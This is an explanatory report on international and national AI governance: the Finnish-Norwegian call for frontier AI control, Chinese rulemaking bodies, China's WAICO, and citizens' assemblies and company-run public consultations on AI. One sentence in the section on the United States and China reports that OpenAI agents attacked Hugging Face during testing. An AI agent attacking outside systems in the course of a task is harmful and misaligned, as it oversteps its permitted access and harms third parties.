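Two days before the briefing, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

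Reports disagree about how many countries signed:

- On 21 September the Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries, in President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The published names agree with this. Finland supplied two of them, its president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.
- On 23 September InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) wrote of 22 countries, which seems to be the number of leaders.
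- In October IPS Journal referred to Finland, Norway and more than 20 others. Either more countries had joined, since the call remained open, or the essay repeats the same confusion.

The call's signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and much of northern Europe. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed. France did not sign even though it was about to chair the Council's briefing, where it would ask for an international framework. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency, test or threshold, and that governments would still have to negotiate all three.

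Stubb and Støre wrote the proposal to attract signatures. They left the form of the body open so as not to put off governments that distrust the UN, and they did not ask anyone to slow AI development down. Stubb would personally like a body within the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre also compared the proposed body to the IAEA. Stubb hopes that both the United States and China will eventually join.

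Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch doubted the whole approach. He said that politicians were losing control of the companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he would instead enforce existing European law and the laws against hacking, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. He is right that enforcement could start sooner, but it would still depend on the United States wherever the evidence, the executives or the computers are there. The call faces the same difficulty.

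### What is missing without the United States and China

Companies in these two countries make nearly all of the most capable models. If neither government took part, the institution Stubb and Støre propose would lack most of what it needs to work.

An AI institution without American or Chinese consent would have no right to enter those countries' laboratories. The IAEA can inspect a reactor because the state that owns it has agreed to inspections. The AI institution could test a model after release, but before release only if the company allowed it. It would also struggle to learn that a model had crossed a threshold, because the first people to know would work for the developer. And it could not verify either country's promises to the other, although each would want that verification above all before accepting any limit on itself. As long as both stay out, each can also cite the other's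 absence as its reason for not joining.

The signatories have some power because they control access to customers and to some essential supplies. The European Commission already enforces duties on any developer that sells a frontier model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Using either form of pressure would invite retaliation, and neither protects against a model that its developer never releases. Unreleased models can still do harm, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing.

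The United States and China have meanwhile begun to talk to each other. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents as one of three tracks under way at the same time, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's universal bodies. A channel between the two might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding within hours, but a third country such as Australia would have no right to be told about an agent on its own servers.

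### Speed and consent

Small meetings have been faster than the UN. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and had a testing agreement with the leading developers by early November. The UN took almost a year to get from its resolution of August 2025 to the first Global Dialogue, which produced no rules. Small meetings also suit technical work such as comparing test results, which a dozen institutes can do together but 193 delegations cannot.

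The IPS Journal essay argues that governments can create an effective body quickly if they first decide what it is for. Its examples include the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The G7 countries started the task force with a handful of others, and more than 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. Countries that fall short can be put on a public list that makes banks wary of them, though most had no part in writing the standards. The task force is effective, but it is also a warning, because governments outside the founding group have resented it for the reason Wagner gave the Council.

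Large meetings have a different weakness, because a single determined state can often remove most of the substance from a text. The essay suggests borrowing the "consensus minus one" rule that members of the OECD's anti-bribery convention use to approve reports on each country. The country under review cannot block the report alone, but two objectors can. The United States would first have to accept such a rule for a frontier AI body, which could then publish a critical finding about an American laboratory over US objections, provided no other member objected.

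Støre sees the UN as the broad forum and the G7 and G20 as places for more focused work, and he has asked Britain to take up the subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027. A division like this seems sensible. A small group with testers could work out how to measure a dangerous capability, and the scientific panel could check its evidence. But the countries that would live with the result need to take part in deciding how much risk to accept and who should bear it. The order also matters, because if the smaller group fixes the thresholds and procedures before opening the finished text for signature, the other governments can only accept it or stay out, which is the choice Cohere faces with SAFA's standards.

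Even a body that includes every country hears only from governments unless it makes other arrangements, and a government may speak for very few of its people. No summit or UN meeting on AI has yet given a deciding vote to anyone from outside government, and a global citizens' assembly could at most advise. China prefers to keep states in charge and has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Governments also lack obvious delegates to send. IPS Journal contrasts AI with banking, where the supervisors who meet in the Basel Committee have similar jobs and powers at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies, so a delegate could agree to a standard in Geneva that nobody at home could apply.

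UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has pushed for global AI rules throughout his term, leaves office at the end of 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. The new Secretary-General will draw up the next list of 40 names for the UN's AI panel, which the United States voted against, when the current members' terms end in 2029.

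## China: participation organised by the state

China argues at the United Nations that states should stay in charge of AI governance, and it organises participation at home in much the same way. Companies and university experts help write Chinese AI rules and have probably changed at least one rule substantially. They work mostly through ministries, committees and associations that the government created or approved. Groups without that approval can comment on published drafts but do not help write them.

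### How a ministry makes a rule

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the office of a Communist Party commission on internet policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both regulates and promotes the technology industry. Most of China's binding AI rules are measures that such ministries issue themselves, without a vote in the legislature. A typical one goes through five stages:

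1. Officials pick a problem, often one that scholars and companies have already written about.
2. They draft a text and discuss it with companies and experts of their own choosing, usually in meetings that leave no public record.
3. The ministry publishes the draft, normally for at least 30 days, and anyone can send comments.
4. Other ministries negotiate changes and may add their names to the final version.
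5. Standards committees turn its general duties into tests that a company can run.

Businesses have a stronger claim to be heard than most other groups. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a notice telling ministries to consult companies and trade associations fully when they draft rules. The notice contained no similar instruction about consumer groups or rights organisations. Ministries do not have to publish the comments they receive or reply to them.

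Companies probably have the most influence at the fifth stage. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, draws the members of its working groups from companies, universities and state institutes, and in 2016 it admitted Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM. In February 2024 it published security requirements for generative AI services. A developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample. Officials would struggle to choose such numbers without engineers who have run similar tests. The drafters of a national standard must also record how they dealt with each comment, mainly for the committee's use. Ministries do not have to do this for comments from the public.

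These requirements deal mostly with what a chatbot tells the public. Dangers from frontier AI, such as loss of human control, appear mainly in voluntary documents, including the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in 2024 and revised in 2025.

### What changed in the generative AI measures of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and took comments until 10 May. The final measures came out on 13 July. They are among the few Chinese AI rules for which outsiders can see a large difference between the draft and final versions.

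| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public |
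| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | Requirement dropped |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | No amounts; existing laws apply |
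| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |

No developer could guarantee accuracy as the draft required, because language models sometimes produce false statements and nobody can verify every sentence in a training set of billions. Chinese legal scholars said so in print during the comment period, and the final text required developers only to try to ensure accuracy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), attributes the softer text partly to criticism from scholars and companies. He also describes how Tencent researchers had earlier promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfake". The CAC used "deep synthesis" in its 2022 rule on the subject.

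Other causes could have produced the same result. The six agencies that joined the CAC included the planning commission and the science ministry, whose job is to promote growth. On 28 April, midway through the comment period, the party's Politburo called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence. A company's objection may have persuaded the CAC directly, or it may have given a rival ministry a good argument. The CAC published neither the comments nor its reasons for each change, so outsiders can't tell which happened. The Brussels drafts also leave the causes of their changes unclear.

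Dropping an impossible duty is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because the duty could not have served the public. Narrowing the security assessment is more debatable, because it released some companies from a check they could have passed. Outsiders could argue about what was feasible, but not about the rule's political purpose. Both versions required content to reflect "core socialist values" and banned anything that incites people to subvert state power.

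### The Alliance and the Association

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, founded in October 2017, is an industry body for Chinese developers that somewhat resembles the Frontier Model Forum, but the developers do not control it. Its founders included the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. Four government bodies guided its creation: MIIT, the CAC, the planning commission and the science ministry. The regulators therefore helped set up the association that represents the companies they regulate, and CAICT has a leading role in running it.

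In December 2024, 17 companies signed the Alliance's AI Safety Commitments, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to manage safety risks through dedicated teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier safety. DeepSeek and Alibaba had stayed out of the Seoul commitments seven months earlier, so the Alliance brought in two prominent developers that two foreign governments had not, but with a weaker text. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Alliance's commitments set no point at which a company must hold back a model.

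The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as the work of senior experts with government support. It is a network of universities and state-backed institutes, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it represents China in talks abroad. Developers take part mostly indirectly, through some member institutes that train models themselves. The members answer to different authorities. MIIT supervises CAICT, the education ministry supervises Tsinghua, and the city of Shanghai backs the laboratory.

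Members of either body can argue in private, and companies can decline to sign voluntary pledges. Public dissent is much rarer, and there is no well-known case of a member openly opposing a position either body had taken. One reason is that developers need the regulator's permission to operate. The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, and any new service that could influence public opinion needs the same approval.

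Chinese executives would probably also hesitate to criticise regulation in public because of what happened to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. In October 2020 he told a conference in Shanghai that China's financial regulation was stifling innovation. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, which would have been the largest ever. Regulators cited changes in financial rules, and the sequence does not prove that the speech was the cause.

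### Who may form an association

China's rules on associations come close to Schmitter's definition of state corporatism. Under 1998 regulations, a social organisation generally needs a government or party-approved body to sponsor it before the civil affairs authorities will register it. The authorities can refuse if an organisation with similar work already exists in the same area and they see no need for another. On that ground, they could refuse scientists who wanted to form a new AI society because they thought the existing one too timid.

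The system has become somewhat looser for business. Since 2013 the government has let many trade associations and scientific groups register without a sponsor, and some places allow more than one association per industry. Groups that defend workers or civil rights have not had the same freedom. Some people avoid these rules by founding a company. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in Beijing and publishes widely in English, is a social enterprise.

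Under a law that took effect in 2017, a foreign NGO must either register an office with the police, which requires a Chinese sponsor from an official list, or run temporary activities through an approved Chinese partner. Chinese groups may not accept money from a foreign NGO that has done neither. Foreign NGOs may not recruit members in mainland China or engage in political activities, so a campaign group such as Article 19 could not open an office in Beijing to criticise a CAC draft. Exchanges between universities fall largely under other rules, so a Cambridge academic can work on a Chinese safety report fairly easily.

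### What the system could satisfy without political pluralism

A process can do well on several of the six general questions without competing parties or free associations. The CAC could publish the names of the companies and scholars it consults before a draft appears, along with its criteria for choosing them. It could also explain the changes it makes to the draft. The national legislature's legal affairs office already tells the press how many comments a bill has received and what the main requests were, so a public summary of comments is compatible with one-party rule.

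Chinese state laboratories may have an advantage in funding and access to information. Much expert work on AI safety in the United States depends on developers for funding or access, while a Chinese state laboratory does not need company money. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of frontier risks in named models from several developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. An institute like this can publicly criticise a company. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, had stopped publishing such reports by August 2026.

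It is harder to appeal against the rules or refuse them. A company can sue the CAC over a fine, but a Chinese court cannot strike down the measures behind the fine. Citizens and companies may ask the State Council to review a ministry's rule that they believe conflicts with higher law, but the State Council also directs the ministries. The measures are binding, so a developer cannot refuse them the way Meta refused to sign the European Code.

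The other limit is that the state would still decide who met the published criteria, however good they were, and could take away a critic's registration, sponsor or job. State-approved experts can say that a company's safeguard fails or that a ministry's demand is unworkable, but they can hardly say that the government is using safety rules to control speech or shielding a favoured company after an accident, because they would be criticising the body that approved them.

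### How Chinese authors describe multistakeholder governance

Two reports from the World Internet Conference set out an official-leaning view of who should take part: *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025) and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. It grew out of an annual event that the CAC helped to host, and its first chairman also headed the CAC.

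| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-leads | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, University of Cambridge | The same two; Zeng now at Renmin University and the Beijing institute |
| Writing group | The Beijing institute, the Academy and its university, and conference staff | The Beijing institute, Renmin University, the Academy's university and conference staff |
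| Chinese companies among the contributors | Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, Lenovo, ZTE and state telecoms companies | Most of these, plus Huawei, Baidu, Ant Group and 360 |
| Foreign contributors | Academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia; Sri Lanka's cyber emergency team | Many of these, plus the French non-profit SaferAI, the British Standards Institution and UNESCO's regional office |

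Foreign experts had a real role, but mainly as contributors and commenters. Apart from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was a co-lead, the people responsible for the text came from Chinese institutions. Neither list includes a Chinese trade union, consumer group or rights organisation. The later report states that its conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country, so being listed is weak evidence that someone agreed with everything in it.

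The 2025 report argues, as an EU policy paper might, that rules written by a single actor lose legitimacy and public trust and cope badly with complex risks. It warns that large technology companies may have too much influence on public policy, which can lead to lenient regulation or even "regulatory capture" and leave the public interest badly protected. It also warns that commercial pressure threatens the independence of research. It proposes hearings at which several countries would review how an international body had reached a major decision, to guard against unfair procedure.

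It gives national governments the primary responsibility for leading and regulating. Companies build safety into their products and disclose what the products can do, while research institutions test independently. Civil society groups are "value guardians" that conduct research, educate the public and monitor how policy works in practice. Nobody outside government shares in the decision, so the public would be at consultation or just above it on Arnstein's ladder.

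The passage on capture also leaves out the possibility of a ministry pressing a scientific institute for a convenient finding. Every threat to researchers' independence that it describes comes from business. Authors at state institutes would find capture by the state the hardest kind to write about, and the omission is consistent with the gap in what approved experts can say. It is not proof of pressure, because many Western papers on AI capture also cover only companies.

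The 2026 report is more practical. Its section on participation assigns duties according to who controls a model, who has the information and who can respond to an accident. Evaluators should state their uncertainties and conflicts of interest, and companies should give them the conditions they need to work. The public should have channels for reporting harm that protect their privacy and provide a response. The section does not repeat the warning about capture. It also reduces the public's role from guarding values to sending feedback and taking part in oversight.

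### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes.

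The entertainment site Supercar Blondie published the full list of signatories in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Its regional totals match those in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong.

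| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
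| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These make 37, but the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave the number of founding members as 38 on 9 November, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. China had become the first to ratify the agreement on 6 November, when the standing committee of its legislature approved it, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru. The organisation was still being set up at that point, and Guo spoke of getting it into operation.

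Accounts of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's functions differ in emphasis. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source AI. Klerk.ru adds joint research and education, help in coordinating national strategies, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. In The Indian Express' *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, an Indian lawyer and digital rights researcher also mentions matching the supply of AI with demand, which could mean helping Chinese companies find customers. None of these accounts includes testing frontier models or stopping a dangerous one.

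According to the same essay, membership is open only to countries, and any interested country can join. The published summaries mention no seat, vote or observer status for companies or civil society groups. They also give no voting rule or division of costs, so it is not yet clear how much a small member could affect a decision that China opposed.

### The case for a route through Shanghai

The best argument for WAICO is that it admits countries that other AI initiatives had left out. Of its first 29 members, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Most of the others could not meet the entry conditions of the international network of AI safety institutes, whereas WAICO requires only signature and ratification.

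UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed WAICO in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the Global South and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If every place went to the other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year. That is modest, but a ministry with 27 newly trained officials could follow a debate on standards that it previously had to skip. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report shows the need for training. Of the 24 countries it assessed, most of them fairly rich, fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

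Joining WAICO has not forced countries to choose a side. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan joined and also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing, which China did not sign. A government that takes part in both can compare what each offers and press for more.

The objections to WAICO concern its reach and independence. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29, and the Indian lawyer expects China's leading role to limit the organisation's growth outside the Global South. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and keeps the treaty, and it is by far the strongest AI developer among the members. If the organisation adopted common standards, they might well resemble those that TC260 and Chinese companies had already written. Other members would then be in the position Cohere fears with SAFA, although they would at least have had a seat in the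 organisation.

WAICO's member states can dissent in a way that a Chinese company cannot. Indonesia does not need the CAC's approval to operate, and Brazil could publish its objection to a standard without permission. But WAICO lacks a place for people who disagree with their own government. In Belarus, Myanmar and Nicaragua, independent groups face severe restrictions, and national delegations will represent few of their views. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa have active digital rights organisations and courts that rule against ministers. They could include such groups in their delegations from the first meeting and propose observer seats for the rest.

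## Citizens' assemblies and company-run public consultations

People outside companies, laboratories and campaign groups can comment on a Californian bill or a Chinese draft, but they rarely meet the people who write the text. Citizens' assemblies offer them another way to take part. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot so that the group resembles the wider population, give them time and evidence, and ask for recommendations. AI companies have also run cheaper consultations online, mostly about how their chatbots should behave.

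### From the lottery to the recommendation

Most assemblies go through five stages:

1. The organisers send invitations to people or addresses chosen at random. Most recipients decline or never answer.
2. From those who accept, the organisers draw a second sample that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region.
3. Members hear from experts and interest groups and question them.
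4. They discuss the evidence in small groups, usually with a trained facilitator, and draft proposals.
5. They vote on the proposals and hand them to whoever set up the assembly.

The second draw is necessary because people who accept such invitations differ from those who don't. Suppose 500 people accept, and 300 of them have a degree, compared with only 30 per cent of the population. To fill 100 seats, the organisers would draw 30 of the 300 graduates and 70 of the 200 others. A volunteer without a degree would be three and a half times as likely to get a seat as a graduate. The method corrects only for traits that the organisers count, so people who distrust public bodies, or who can't get a weekend off work, may still be missing.

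An experiment in New Hampshire in 2026 shows how quickly such a group can agree. A non-profit chose 56 residents by lot and gave them three days to work on the state's housing shortage, according to Wilkinson's *When a Lottery Beat the Legislature*. They agreed on six proposals, each with at least 70 per cent support. Wilkinson credits the lottery, because none of the residents had to win a primary or please a donor. But they also didn't have to find funding for the proposals or defend them to voters. Twelve legislators, six from each party, will choose which proposals become bills in January 2027.

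Belgium has made assemblies a permanent part of government. In Brussels, 45 citizens and 15 members of the regional parliament propose policies together, and elected politicians decide whether to adopt them (Internazionale, *Prove pratiche di democrazia*, 2026). In East Belgium, the German-speaking region, a council of citizens chosen by lot picks the topics for each assembly. The region's parliament has to debate the assembly's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

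Elsewhere, the effect of citizens' assemblies has depended on what politicians did afterwards. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and 66 per cent voted to lift the ban. France's president promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. On Arnstein's ladder, an assembly that can only make recommendations counts as consultation, however long its members deliberate.

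### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. The chatbot produces pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Training then makes answers of that kind more likely.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experiment's sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and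 cast 38,252 votes.

Participants did not receive the kind of briefing that a citizens' assembly gives its members, and the researchers made many choices for them. The researchers wrote 21 opening statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They deleted one statement that would have had the AI report illegal activity, because the model could not do this. An AI agent with access to email now could, so deleting that statement today would remove a real policy choice.

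### How Polis scores agreement across groups

Polis looks for statements that people with different outlooks both support. It first sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted. For each group, it then estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Multiplying these estimates gives the group-informed consensus score, which lies between 0 and 1. The added 1 and 2 keep an estimate from being too close to 0 or 1 when few people have voted. If only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1.

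Suppose there are two groups, and 100 people in the larger one and 20 in the smaller one vote on two statements:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Score | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80 of 100 agree: 81/102 = 0.79 | 10 of 20 agree: 11/22 = 0.50 | 0.40 | 75% |
| Statement B | 65 of 100 agree: 66/102 = 0.65 | 14 of 20 agree: 15/22 = 0.68 | 0.44 | 66% |

A simple vote would favour statement A, but Polis ranks statement B higher because A split the smaller group in half. A statement's score also depends on the number of groups. If 85 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.72 with two groups and about 0.61 with three, so scores from different consultations are hard to compare.

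Anthropic's participants fell into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723, which a statement would reach if about 85 per cent of each group supported it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, since the larger group could not pass a statement that the smaller one opposed. But Polis protects only minorities that vote alike. Disabled people, for instance, might share a strong interest in one statement but disagree about everything else. The software would then spread them across both groups and give their votes on that statement no extra weight.

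### What the experiment changed

The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's, but put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models performed about equally in language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The tests did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, so they cannot establish that the public got the behaviour it asked for.

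These were research models, but the project had a small, traceable effect on a product. Anthropic said in March 2024 that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The company chose that principle from the contributions of about 1,000 people.

### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 to each of 10 outside teams, selected from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design consultations. The teams recruited their own participants and tried different methods, so the programme had no single sample or result. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who advised the programme, was disappointed. She writes in the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

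OpenAI has also asked the public more directly. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, describes an exercise with the company in which 1,000 American survey participants helped set the agenda for an online forum. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people in several countries with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It reported that most views matched the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. Participants could see these changes, but OpenAI decided which disagreements led to them.

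Meta came closest to holding a real assembly. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, who met in small online groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual-reality products. Meta held two more of these Community Forums, on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024. Each had more than 1,000 participants, from both Western and developing countries, who discussed questions such as how open a chatbot should be with its users and how long a company should keep their data. Stanford's lab surveys participants before and after they deliberate, so organisers can see which opinions change.

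The forums advised Meta, which kept control of its rules. In 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, called the affair a reminder that small groups often write the rules for AI behaviour behind closed doors. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that ran Meta's forums, and so has an interest in their success.

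### What the companies do in 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but without the public. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. That group was about 80 times as large as the 2023 group but had less say, because its members answered questions but did not vote on any principle. They were also all Claude users, who differ from the rest of the public.

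In her essay, Landemore urged OpenAI to finish what it had started and Meta to turn its forums into a permanent institution. Neither had done so by August. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators slightly more access, but these evaluators are specialists rather than members of the public.

Other attempts at public participation in AI have similar limits. A review of 80 participatory AI initiatives found that most consulted people on narrow details and few let them make any decisions. For example, a hospital that has decided to buy a diagnostic tool might then ask patients how the tool should word its warnings. Their advice could improve the wording, but patients who object to the purchase would have no chance to say so.

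### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose giving the public a much larger question, how fast developers should advance. A citizens' assembly would consider it, representing humanity's diversity and independent of both the companies and national governments. Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for choosing citizens at random to help govern AI.

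They compare the race between developers to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will. In the AI race, the stag is a shared slowdown and the hare is the lead a company or country gains by racing on.

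A hypothetical example shows how much trust a shared slowdown takes. Suppose it is worth 4 to a developer, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. With one rival, a developer should slow down only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the rival will too. With four rivals who decide independently, it must be about 93 per cent sure that each will slow down.

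Landemore and Tang therefore want a way to verify what each developer does and a witness all sides trust. The evaluators that were promised in September could do the checking. But the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government would have little reason to trust their reports. An independent assembly could be more credible, though it would still have to get its facts from someone with access to the models.

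The argument also assumes that everyone prefers a shared slowdown to winning. A government that would rather win alone faces a prisoner's dilemma instead, where proof that rivals have slowed down is a reason to speed up. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). If he meant it, reassurance alone would not change American policy.

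### Five tests of the plan

Landemore's August essay answers many of the practical objections to a global assembly. It is about what AI is for, a broader subject than pace, and proposes three tiers:

1. Within months, AI models would consult people through platforms such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI and produce an interim draft, with results for each region.
2. Participants would then deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
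3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead up to a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The plan's weakest point is its mandate, because no electorate or treaty has authorized a global assembly to decide anything about AI. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them without throwing them out. But those states had parliaments that could make the corrections, and a global assembly would have no such body behind it. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and governments to give the process official standing, which is hard to reconcile with the independence from governments that she and Tang call for in September. The American and Chinese governments have also shown little enthusiasm. Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as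 exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). The UN General Assembly could still set up an assembly by majority vote, which is how it approved its scientific panel over American opposition.

Landemore points to Anthropic's experiment as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. That experiment tested a chatbot's manners and biases, which people can judge from everyday experience, so it provides little evidence about whether they could judge a biological-weapons evaluation. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from August 2026, argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility but are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes specialised knowledge and may involve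 information that is dangerous to share. Decisions about the pace of AI involve both norms and technical knowledge. An assembly could decide how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster medical research, but it would need specialists to tell it how large the risk is.

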